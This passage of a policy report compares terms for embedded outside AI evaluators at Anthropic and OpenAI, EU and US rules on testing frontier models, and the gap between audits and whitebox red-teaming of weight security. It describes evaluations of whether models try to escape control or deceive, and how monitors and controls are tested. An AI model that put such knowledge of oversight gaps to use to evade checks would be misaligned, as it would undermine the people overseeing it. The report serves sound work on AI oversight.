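OpenAI seems to have used its power to remove material sparingly. METR reports that OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions, apart from the cases the report points out. The fixed list of questions may have been the more serious limit, because it could keep investigators from looking for evidence in the first place, whereas they can tell readers when a company has removed evidence they found.

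### Employee-like access at Anthropic

In September 2026, after the Hugging Face breach, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI both promised to give outside evaluators access like an employee's. That month Anthropic also signed the voluntary White House Accord, which includes a pledge to work with outside auditors or evaluators. The engagements that followed mostly assess how models behave and how the companies manage the risks, and none is a whitebox attack on the network that holds the weights. They are still the best recent evidence of how much access companies will grant outsiders, and on what terms.

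Anthropic's arrangement with six people from METR began on 15 October. 春夏冬 (2026) reports in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* that they have company hardware, a place to work, and almost the same access to internal tools and systems as Anthropic's own risk-assessment team. Anthropic can't veto their conclusions, according to Boero (2026) in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*. But it can require them to remove certain sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes (2026) in *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*.

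Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company wants the public to be able to hold it to account, but can't publish everything relevant to safety because some of the information would help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive. Evaluators can read that information and publish their reasoned conclusions about it. Anthropic says evaluators should hold no shares in the company and should not depend on it financially or operationally, though Accenture would have trouble meeting the second condition.

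The lack of a veto is an improvement on earlier terms. When METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's post, and OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that relied on non-public information. METR didn't change its conclusions after the review, but it warned readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

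Redaction can still remove much of what a reader needs. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published three weeks after the October announcement, examines how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR could freely publish its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information in the post and removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold confidential information that could speed up other AI developers.

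METR had the right to disclose all this, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Readers therefore know roughly what is missing, but they can't check how METR interpreted it. This matters because METR says much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

### OpenAI's four agreements

OpenAI followed on 16 November with narrower agreements. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four assessors: Apollo Research, METR, the nonprofit research lab Transluce, and Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of AI models. OpenAI may redact confidential information and ask the assessors to delay publication.

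Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a four-month project in which a team of six will investigate whether models try to undermine the mechanisms that keep them, or their successors, under control. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes more of Apollo's terms. OpenAI can't ask for a redaction just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so and explain how this limits its conclusions.

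Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the most detailed terms. From early December, Transluce's staff will spend six weeks at OpenAI checking how well OpenAI's tests detect deception, manipulation and similar behaviour. Transluce accepts no payment, but OpenAI pays for computing and provides devices and a workspace. OpenAI must approve each team member and decides every request for further access. Transluce may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, but it will report which requests OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions.

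The Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive an unredacted copy of Transluce's findings, and Transluce can take disputes directly to the committee. A few people with authority over OpenAI will therefore see the evidence that the public can't, which makes it harder for the company's managers to hide a finding by redacting it.

In its first assessment, METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for good results. METR can set its own priorities within that run, and it also expects to test OpenAI's monitors again. Goodfire will help OpenAI monitor and debug training, and its main readers will be OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz thinks this looks much like contract work. He also cites a news report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire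 declined.

The table sets these terms beside those of the Hugging Face inquiry. A dash marks a term that remains unclear.

| Engagement | Staff | Length | Scope | What the company may redact | Right to describe limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | 6 | Ongoing | Risks from Anthropic's models and practices | Certain sensitive findings; in the November report, anything non-public | Yes, including whether conclusions relied on redacted evidence |
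| Apollo Research at OpenAI | 6 | 4 months | Attempts by models to escape control | Confidential information, but not because a finding is unfavourable | Yes, including any refusal to confirm what employees said |
| METR at OpenAI | – | – | One large training run, then the monitors | Confidential information | – |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Not announced | 6 weeks | OpenAI's own alignment tests | Intellectual property and other non-public information; no results on internal-only models | Yes, including refused requests for access |
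| Goodfire at OpenAI | – | – | Model internals during training | Confidential information | – |
| Hugging Face inquiry | 3 | 6 days | Seven agreed questions | Anything non-public | Yes, the report stated whether redactions mattered |

### What the critics want

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised "employee-like access" in September, but Transluce says its own access isn't comparable. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, points out that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two of the four seem free to talk to employees. Even Apollo has to involve OpenAI before a substantive conversation with an employee whom the company hasn't approved in advance. These limits concern Von Arx because employees can tell outsiders what the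 outsiders have overlooked.

Having managers sit in on its conversations with engineers would seriously handicap a red team. An engineer who knows about an undocumented shortcut between two systems could save the team weeks of work, but may not want to mention it while a manager is listening.

OpenAI replied to NPR that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluation and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It said assessors can ask to speak to other employees and can seek an official statement about things they have learned informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work on outside assurance, argued that the assessors have deep access to some of the company's most sensitive tools and models. Both sides may be right, since an assessor can have deep access to a small area. Mowshowitz welcomes the programme because OpenAI started it voluntarily, but considers it a retreat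 from Altman's promise.

Gyges argues more broadly against relying on METR, which has about 35 employees while Anthropic has thousands. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to people at AI companies. Anthropic compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks, but Gyges replies that Anthropic could send METR away, whereas a bank can't opt out of supervision. Gyges wrote this a month before Anthropic announced that it would have no veto over publication, which addresses part of the complaint. But the right to publish doesn't give METR the power to stay or to make Anthropic fix the problems METR finds.

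The Evaluator Forum's letter sets a higher standard than either company's terms. Its signatories want companies to use several evaluators and let them explain where they disagree. They also want the same access as a company's most privileged employees, including private conversations with relevant staff. They say redactions should be temporary and protect only critical interests such as privacy, security and intellectual property. Jacob Steinhardt, the chief executive of Transluce, signed the letter in a personal capacity two months before Transluce announced its much more restricted pilot. Evaluators who want internal access evidently have to accept weaker terms than they think proper, at least at first.

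### Terms for a whitebox team

Jacob Charnock, the first author of the study that proposed the AL1 to AL3 scale, also led *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, which the nonprofit research organisation GovAI published in September 2026. The paper examines seven questions about how to arrange embedded work: scope, information gathering, duration, timing, terms of engagement, disclosure and escalation. It recommends continuous assessment, with detailed public reports at least every three months and a clear way to escalate disputes. Apollo's pilot would meet the quarterly rate with two reports in four months, but it then ends. Transluce's pilot ends after six weeks, although Transluce and OpenAI intend to follow it with a fuller assessment in early 2027.

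GovAI also proposes that assessors examine the security controls and permissions for a company's own AI agents. This part of its proposal is the closest to whitebox red-teaming, because an agent with too many permissions could give an intruder a route to the weights. OpenAI's first assessments focus on alignment and safeguards instead.

OpenAI's programme can give assessors source code, depending on what each evaluation needs, according to the announcement that Mowshowitz quotes. This is encouraging for whitebox work. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic mentioned sharing source code in its account of the government engagements of 2025. OpenAI may have meant only the code for training and testing models, which would reveal little about how it protects its servers, but it has accepted that outsiders can read some of its code on its premises under a confidentiality agreement.

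A whitebox team would need somewhat different rules on publication. A company has a good reason to keep a flaw secret until it has fixed the flaw and someone has checked the repair, but a much weaker reason after that. The letter's time limit on redactions suits such flaws better than trade secrets about training, which may stay valuable for years. The contract would also need a final deadline for publishing at least a general account of each flaw. Otherwise, the company could keep a finding out of the public report indefinitely by never finishing the repair.

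## Do laws and company commitments require such testing?

None of the main EU and US measures requires the whitebox red-teaming that RAND recommends, though the EU comes closest. Anthropic and OpenAI chose to give outside evaluators access and largely set the terms, but a law could limit that choice.

### The EU's Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act requires companies that make the most capable general-purpose models to test them adversarially and to protect the models and the equipment that holds them. A separate Code of Practice, published in July 2025, gives the details. Signing is voluntary, but according to the European Commission's web page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, companies can show that they comply with the Act by following the Code. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have signed. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta isn't listed as a signatory.

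That chapter requires companies to have qualified independent evaluators test a new model for serious risks, unless the model is about as safe as one the company has already assessed, or the company looked early for evaluators and found nobody suitable. Evaluators must get "adequate" access, which can include activations, gradients, the model's written reasoning and a version with the fewest safeguards. The Code gives 20 working days as a suitable period for most tests, far longer than the few days some evaluators have had.

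The access list doesn't mention source code, though it includes "other technical details". Much of it applies only "as appropriate", so the company makes the first judgement about what is appropriate. But the company must tell the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, what access the evaluators received.

The Code also protects outsiders who test a model after its release. If they follow the company's disclosure procedure, the company can't normally delay or block publication of their findings for more than 30 working days. Most embedded evaluators have negotiated less favorable publication terms.

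The security rules require much less involvement from outsiders. Each company sets a "Security Goal" that names the attackers it intends to stop, which must include insiders and non-state outside groups. The Code doesn't name a RAND security level and mentions RAND's study only as an example of relevant guidance, but its definition of the outside group is nearly identical to RAND's definition of the SL3 syndicate, with the budget in euros instead of dollars. A signatory therefore has to prepare for SL3's outside attacker but doesn't have to adopt SL3's tests.

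The Code calls for "frequent red-teaming as appropriate" to check who can get into the company's networks and buildings, but employees may do it. It calls for outside security reviews only where "internal expertise is inadequate", and few companies are likely to say their own expertise is inadequate. A company can also replace either measure with another that achieves the same aim. Software that can access unreleased weights needs a security review, but an automated one may be enough. No provision entitles a red team to see the company's design or code.

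Companies don't have to secure a model that is less capable than one anybody can download. This is reasonable, since a thief would gain little, and the duty therefore ends for older models once open ones surpass them.

The AI Office receives each company's report on its model, including any available reports from outside evaluators and security reviewers. A company may redact the AI Office's copy only on the basis of national security law. It must normally update the report at least every six months for its most capable models. The public receives at most a summary.

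### What the Commission can demand

Since August 2026 the Commission has also been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on these models. Article 92 lets it evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can do this to investigate a serious risk, or to check whether a company is complying when the company's documents are not enough to tell. It can request access to the model through an ordinary interface or other technical means, "including source code". A company that refuses risks a fine of up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

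The Commission's right of access is the strongest in any of the measures covered here, but it applies to a model. The Commission could use it to check a company's security, because the Act includes a security duty, but it is much less clear that the Commission could order experts to attack the company's live network. An evaluation also happens only if the Commission decides to start one, whereas a bank's red-team test takes place every three years whether or not anyone suspects a problem.

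### California and New York

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish and follow a safety framework. The framework must describe how the company uses third parties to assess catastrophic risks and the measures against them, and how it protects unreleased weights from theft. The law does not require the testing itself.

The law gives companies a reason to keep their promises vague. If a company promises to have outsiders attack its systems every year, it has to do so, and the state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a violation. Promising only to consider outside help leaves a company with almost nothing to violate. An earlier bill, SB 1047, would have required an annual outside audit, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024.

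Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025, after agreeing to changes that brought it close to California's law. It is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. The Act creates an oversight office inside the Department of Financial Services, which also supervises banks. Some of the department's staff may therefore know what a serious security test involves, but the Act doesn't require the office to order one.

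### The White House Accord

The federal government relies on voluntary promises. In June 2026 President Trump signed an order that gives national security agencies up to 30 days to review the models with the strongest hacking abilities, if the companies agree. The order doesn't let the government approve or block a release, according to Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026).

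The White House Accord followed in September. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes its four layers. A company sets up internal controls, an internal team checks that they work, an independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses them, and an independent committee of the board oversees everyone involved. Trump called the accord morally binding, but it creates no legal duty.

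In December the six signatories (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) agreed on dates.

| Deadline | What each company has agreed to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal safety team, hire an outside auditor, and announce a timetable for technical controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for the controls, and aim to hold a board committee meeting on compliance |

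The auditors will be in place up to a month before the standards are, so at first they may have no agreed standards to audit against. They also have no deadline for finishing, as Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

The accord is also mostly about how models behave, not whether their weights are secure. The White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* assigns the auditor to monitor "model safety". The controls are meant to stop models from getting into other people's systems, and Mascellino's account of them doesn't mention stopping people from getting into the company's systems and taking the model. A company could hire an auditor to cover both, but that would go beyond the published terms.

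Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, alleges a "giant loophole" in the accord and asks who audits the auditors. Desai runs a firm that sells this kind of assurance and would probably gain from stricter rules, but the question is fair. The published accounts don't mention any required qualifications for auditors.

| Measure | Does it require outside testing? | Does it cover theft of the weights? | What access does it guarantee? | Who checks? |
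|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | For models, with exceptions; not for most companies' security | Yes | "Adequate" access to the model | AI Office |
| AI Act, Article 92 | Only if the Commission decides to evaluate | Probably, as part of compliance | The model, including source code | The Commission or its experts |
| SB 53 | No, only a description of the company's practice | Yes, by description | None | California's attorney general |
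| RAISE Act | No, much as in California | Yes, by description | None | New York's new office and attorney general |
| White House Accord | An audit of controls | Not explicitly | None specified | The auditor and the company's own board |

### Why an audit is not an attack

An auditor checks whether a control exists and whether people follow it, while a red team tries to get around it. For example, if a company requires two people to approve any change to sensitive code, an auditor might pick 40 changes from the past year's log and look for two approvals on each. If 1 percent of the logged changes lacked a second approval, the auditor would still have about a two in three chance of finding no violations in the sample.

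A larger sample would fix that, but it wouldn't reveal changes that were never logged, which are a worse problem. If an old maintenance account can change the code without creating a log entry, the auditor could check every entry for the year and find nothing wrong. A red team that had read the code would look for such an account and try to use it.

An auditor can check routines across the whole company, such as whether it screens new staff and finishes repairs. A red team might defeat the approval rule once and learn nothing about those routines. Auditors can also order attacks as part of their work, and a good one probably would, but a contract that only requires them to check whether controls are "working" doesn't oblige them to.

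### What the companies promise

AI companies also publish frameworks that set out what they will do as their models become more dangerous. They revise these often, so the comparison uses specific editions, identified by date.

| Framework | Security it aims at | Outside testing it promises |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025 editions) | ASL-3, meant to stop most attackers, including criminal groups, but not the most sophisticated states or insiders | Expects periodic, broad tests by independent expert red-teamers, along with audits |
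| OpenAI, *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) | Its own "High" standard, with no RAND level | Regular checks of security by third-party auditors; outside stress tests of safeguards if OpenAI thinks a release warrants them |
| Google DeepMind, *Frontier Safety Framework* (September 2025) | Roughly RAND's SL2 for most dangerous abilities, SL3 for models that greatly speed up AI research, and SL4 for those that could automate it | Outside evaluation of models where useful; no commitment to an outside attack on its network |

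Anthropic's wording was the closest to RAND's. Anthropic asked for well-known experts with a record in competitions, which resembles RAND's demand for an elite team. But it said only that it expected to run the tests, and it didn't specify a budget or promise design documents, code or logins. ASL-3 is also weaker than SL3 against insiders, because Anthropic left the more sophisticated ones out of scope.

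Google DeepMind's framework is the easiest to compare with RAND's because it uses RAND's levels. RAND's SL3 includes the outside red team, so a company must hire one to fully meet SL3. But Google DeepMind aims only for security "generally aligned" with a level, and could reasonably argue that this doesn't bind it to every measure.

In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its policy to separate what it will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The new version relies heavily on regular risk reports, some of which outsiders review. Outside review could expose weak reasoning about security, but reading a report doesn't test whether the security measures work.

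A company may do more than its framework promises. For example, OpenAI hired SpecterOps to simulate attacks on its infrastructure, although OpenAI's framework mentions only audits. A company can also stop such voluntary work, and outsiders might not notice.

### Assurance levels

Brundage and colleagues' proposal is more demanding than any of these measures. They want auditors to examine the whole company and give each audit one of their four AI Assurance Levels. They don't assign source code to a particular level in their summary, so the last column of this table is an inference from what each level has to establish.

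| Level | What the audit offers | Status in January 2026 | Would it need design and code? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Conclusions mainly about a particular system, with heavy reliance on what the company provides | The best current practice; recommended as a starting point for all frontier AI | Probably not |
| AAL-2 | A broader view of the company, with more non-public information and less reliance on its statements | A near-term goal for the leading companies | Design documents, and code for the most important controls |
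| AAL-3 | Fewer assumptions taken for granted | Not yet feasible | Yes |
| AAL-4 | Enough evidence to rule out serious deception by the company | Not yet feasible | Yes, with proof that the code matches the running system |

RAND's exercise doesn't fit neatly on this scale. Brundage and colleagues consider AAL-3 out of reach, but a company could commission such an exercise today, because a red team only has to find a way in, not establish that everything the company says is true. The exercise would work well alongside an audit at AAL-2, where the auditor could treat the red team's report as evidence that didn't come from management.

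Brundage and colleagues also want findings to expire when the assumptions behind them stop being true. This would suit security tests particularly well. If a company moved to a new data centre, a red team's earlier result would lapse that day, so people would not keep relying on it until the next test. They propose a non-profit body to oversee the auditors, with the power to withdraw accreditation, similar to the body that oversees the accountants of US public companies.

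The paper's contributors include staff from METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which would all have more work if companies adopted the paper's proposals. These contributors also know better than most people what companies currently refuse to show.

### Should such testing be compulsory?

The main argument for a law is that a company doesn't suffer all the harm when its model is stolen. If criminals use the stolen model to attack hospitals, the hospitals and their patients suffer most of it. A company that weighs only its own losses will therefore spend too little on finding its weaknesses. Brundage and colleagues note that publishing more information can't solve this, because many of the important details should stay secret and take an expert to interpret.

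Voluntary schemes also miss companies that decline to join, which may be the ones that most need testing. A careful company pays for testers and risks a delayed release while its competitors do neither. A compulsory test would put the same burden on all of them, an argument Europe already accepts for banks.

A shortage of skilled testers is a weaker objection to requiring such tests at SL3 than at SL4. At SL3, six companies that each needed 600 person-days a year would need 3,600 in total, or about 16 full-time people. At SL4, each company would need 100 specialists for a year, so the six would need 600 people, many with experience of foreign intelligence services. A law that required this today would probably produce tests in name only.

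A more serious worry is that companies would do the minimum if testing were compulsory, by hiring the cheapest team that satisfies the rule. Brundage and colleagues warn that audits could turn into a "checkbox exercise". A legal minimum can also be low, as in the bank rules, under which a team of three can be enough. Lawmakers could reduce the problem by specifying which attacker the team must imitate and what access it must receive, and by letting a regulator approve the team and the scope. They would do better not to specify the methods, because AI agents are changing them from month to month.

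Compulsory testing also creates a security risk, because a regulator that collected reports on every leading company would hold a list of ways to attack all of their systems. The regulator could reduce this risk by reading the reports on the companies' premises and recording only each flaw's severity and whether someone had confirmed that it was fixed.

It also matters which government orders the testing. Most of the companies in these schemes are American, and the US government might object if European officials sent a team to read the security design of a company it considers a strategic asset. A US law would avoid that problem. The accord acknowledges that Congress or regulators might eventually turn its measures into law, but Trump told reporters that AI companies should police themselves.

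The evidence for RAND's six conditions is also limited, since it rests on expert judgement, and that is a good reason not to write them all into law at once. Doing nothing is harder to justify, because voluntary testing has produced so little public evidence that waiting for more may not help. A legislature could start by requiring each company to disclose whether outsiders have attacked the security of its model weights in the past year, who they were, and whether they had the design, the code and a login. California's law already requires companies to publish a framework, and this disclosure would add only a few lines to it.
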